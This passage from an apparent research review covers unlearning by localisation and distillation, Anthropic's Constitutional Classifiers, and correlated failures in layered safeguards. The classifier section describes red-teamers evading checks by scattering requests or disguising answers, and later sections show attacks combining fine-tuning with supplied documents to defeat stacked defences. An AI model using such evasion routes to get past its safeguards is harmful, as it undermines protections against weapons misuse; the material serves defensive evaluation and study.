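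They measured this tolerance by trying to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as if it had read 965,000 Spanish tokens in ordinary training, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish instead, the model would have trained on all 144 million unlabelled tokens in the ordinary way.

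A more realistic test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After localisation, recovering it took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 million after a filter that removed only biology articles. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science matched localisation's 92 million tokens, but the model lost more of those subjects. Localisation required 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Part of its resistance to relearning may be due to the model being slightly weaker, because its lead over the milder filter disappeared late in fine-tuning when the models compared had equal general ability.

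The method also gives the developer two models, one with the knowledge and one without. Trusted biologists could use the first, but the developer would have to keep its weights secure. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several removable modules, so one training run can serve users with different permissions. The isolation is deliberately incomplete. Text meant for a module sometimes also updates the shared core, and in the paper's realistic experiments it does so half the time.

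*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts and trains the router to avoid them on ordinary text, although this can interfere with learning to predict that text. Attention layers in such models usually process every token, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain after those experts are deleted.

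Shilov and colleagues expect their model to use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, as a filtered model does. Models trained with the other localisation methods would probably do the same, since none of these methods removes a model's ability to read its prompt.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering and localisation require retraining from scratch with labelled data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get a similar result from a finished model using fewer resources.

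Lee and colleagues first tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned a skill would remove the skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both came to match the oracle almost exactly. When fine-tuned on Korean, the student that began as the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the oracle. The same happened when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. So two models can give nearly the same answers while one retains far more of a suppressed skill in its weights.

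A developer normally has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. Fresh students again relearned more slowly than the teacher for all three unlearning methods. The teacher's quality matters, though. Their RMU teacher for arithmetic kept only 62% accuracy on the wanted problems, compared with 80% for the best method, and its student was less resistant to relearning. *DUET* (2026) found that a teacher badly damaged by gradient ascent passed on the damage without producing good forgetting.

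Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried starting from a partly damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger $\alpha$ made the model more resistant to relearning, but the model then took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while the method used 60% to 80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

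The results on WMDP were weaker. Distillation slowed relearning in Gemma 2 2B, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

Distillation also relies on the student learning only what the teacher's answers show. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that hidden preferences can pass from teacher to student even when their starting weights and architectures differ. Technical knowledge may not be passed on this way. Some of Lee and colleagues' students relearned almost as slowly as the oracle, so little Korean or arithmetic seems to have reached them. A developer would still have to check this for each subject.

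### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

A check on a model's answer can still work when a document supplies facts the model never learned, because the answer has to pass the check wherever the facts came from. Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers got around this pair of classifiers by scattering a request among harmless material or having the model disguise its answer. The prompt and the answer could each look innocent when read alone, like the two channels that reveal a concept only in combination. The team therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt.

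They then reduced the compute the system needed. In a two-stage version, a small classifier reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the guarded model's activations, which takes almost no compute to run. Testers looked for strategies that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

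| System | High-risk failures | Test queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in safety is less certain because there were so few failures. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments to testers along the way.

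The result also depends on who does the testing. In the paid programme, nobody found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions despite the two-stage system. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A successful bypass may also yield a worse answer. Two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues examined cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

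The final system refused one exchange in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably justified. This rate is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens or toxins. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist might meet needless refusals far more often than the average user.

All of this covers only the provider's own service. Even there, a classifier that reads one exchange at a time misses pieces that a user collects in separate conversations.

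### Shared blind spots

The miss rates of two checks in a row don't always multiply. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches the second stage. If each stage independently missed 5% of attacks, the pair would miss $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%, the same as for two parallel routes. Developers can limit this by having the first stage send anything slightly suspicious to the second.

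Even when an attack does have to pass every check, the checks may fail together. Suppose that a share $s$ of attacks fools all three of the earlier checks, which otherwise fail independently and still miss 5% each overall. The share that gets through is then

$$s + \frac{(0.05-s)^3}{(1-s)^2}$$

With no shared blind spot, the rate is the original 0.0125%. If one attack in a thousand falls in a shared blind spot, the rate rises to 0.11%. If one in a hundred does, it rises to 1.01%, about 80 times the original. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot would not bring the rate below $s$.

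This can happen even if the checks have no common flaw. Suppose that 10% of requests are hard to recognise, and that each check misses 41% of those and 1% of the rest. Each check still misses 5% on average, and for any given request the checks fail independently. Yet 0.69% of requests pass all three, and an attacker who sends only hard requests succeeds 6.9% of the time.

Software engineers ran into this problem long ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a study of code written by twelve AI models, in which a majority vote of five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

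Safeguards for language models show the same pattern. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises a test of seven defences on one model. In all 15 pairs that could be measured, the two defences' failures were positively correlated, with coefficients of 0.30 to 0.75. If two defences each miss 5% of attacks, independent failures would let 0.25% through both. A correlation of 0.30 raises that to 1.7%, and 0.75 raises it to 3.8%.

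Much of this correlation may come from the difficulty of the requests rather than from similar mechanisms, because almost all the correlations between different kinds of defence disappeared once the researchers compared requests of similar difficulty. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar result for two probes on the same network. When attackers targeted each probe separately, the probes' failures had a correlation of 0.646, only 0.026 above the paper's baseline. If difficulty is the main cause, a new kind of check will help only if it can recognise the hard requests that the others miss.

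Some combinations do help. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging the scores of their probe and an external classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same attacks they used for testing, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

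*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that layered safety depends on techniques that don't share failure modes. Even techniques with different failure modes may not stop an attacker who can exploit several at once. In O'Brien and colleagues' trial, filtering failed when the prompt supplied the facts, and circuit breaking failed under fine-tuning. Together they covered more attacks than either did alone, but they failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with a prompt that supplied the facts.

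### What a claim of full coverage must state

A claim that an intervention covers every route should first state which behaviour the intervention is meant to prevent, because a model that fails a multiple-choice test may still be able to write a working procedure. The claim should also state what access to the model it assumes, since a classifier gives no protection once the weights are public.

The developer should then list the routes considered and explain how they found them. For an image generator, much of the list comes from how the model's components are connected, though BLOCK's developers had to edit a second text connection in addition to the one their main account describes. For a language model, the list would include other languages, images, speech, retrieved documents, tool output, saved memory and further training, where the assumed access allows them.

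Testers need to recheck the list of routes each time they close one, as conditional co-ablation does for attention heads. They also need to test routes and attacks together as well as separately. O'Brien and colleagues' combined defence would have looked much stronger if they had not tested fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

Trials should include results for a model that was never trained on the suppressed material but was given the same fine-tuning and documents. If that model answers as well as the unlearned model when a document is in the prompt, the problem is what the system lets the model read, and further unlearning won't fix it.

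Finally, the claim should include how much computing the intervention takes, how much ability the model loses and how often it refuses needlessly. Averages can hide the most important losses. In Glarou and Jaggi's trial, every method left performance on general text almost unchanged but made the model worse at biology. A developer should therefore report results for neighbouring subjects separately and measure how often the model refuses requests from people who work in them.

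Such a claim might be limited to a particular hosted model, users who can only send text, and detailed answers to a stated set of weapons questions. It would be much narrower than "the model can't help with weapons", but outsiders could check it.

Testing alone can't show that the list of routes is complete, because each test covers a route someone has already thought of. A model could pass tests on a million different prompts and still produce the forbidden content in response to another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts.

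Testing on random prompts can limit the estimated failure rate only for ordinary use. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03% for prompts from the same source. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and may use a route that prompts from that source never take. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case.

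Proving that an intervention covers every route would require showing, from the system's structure, that all routes pass through one bottleneck and that the check there works. Anyone who can change the weights can also change the routes. For an open-weight model, a developer can therefore report the easiest recovery method found so far, but can't promise that no easier one exists.
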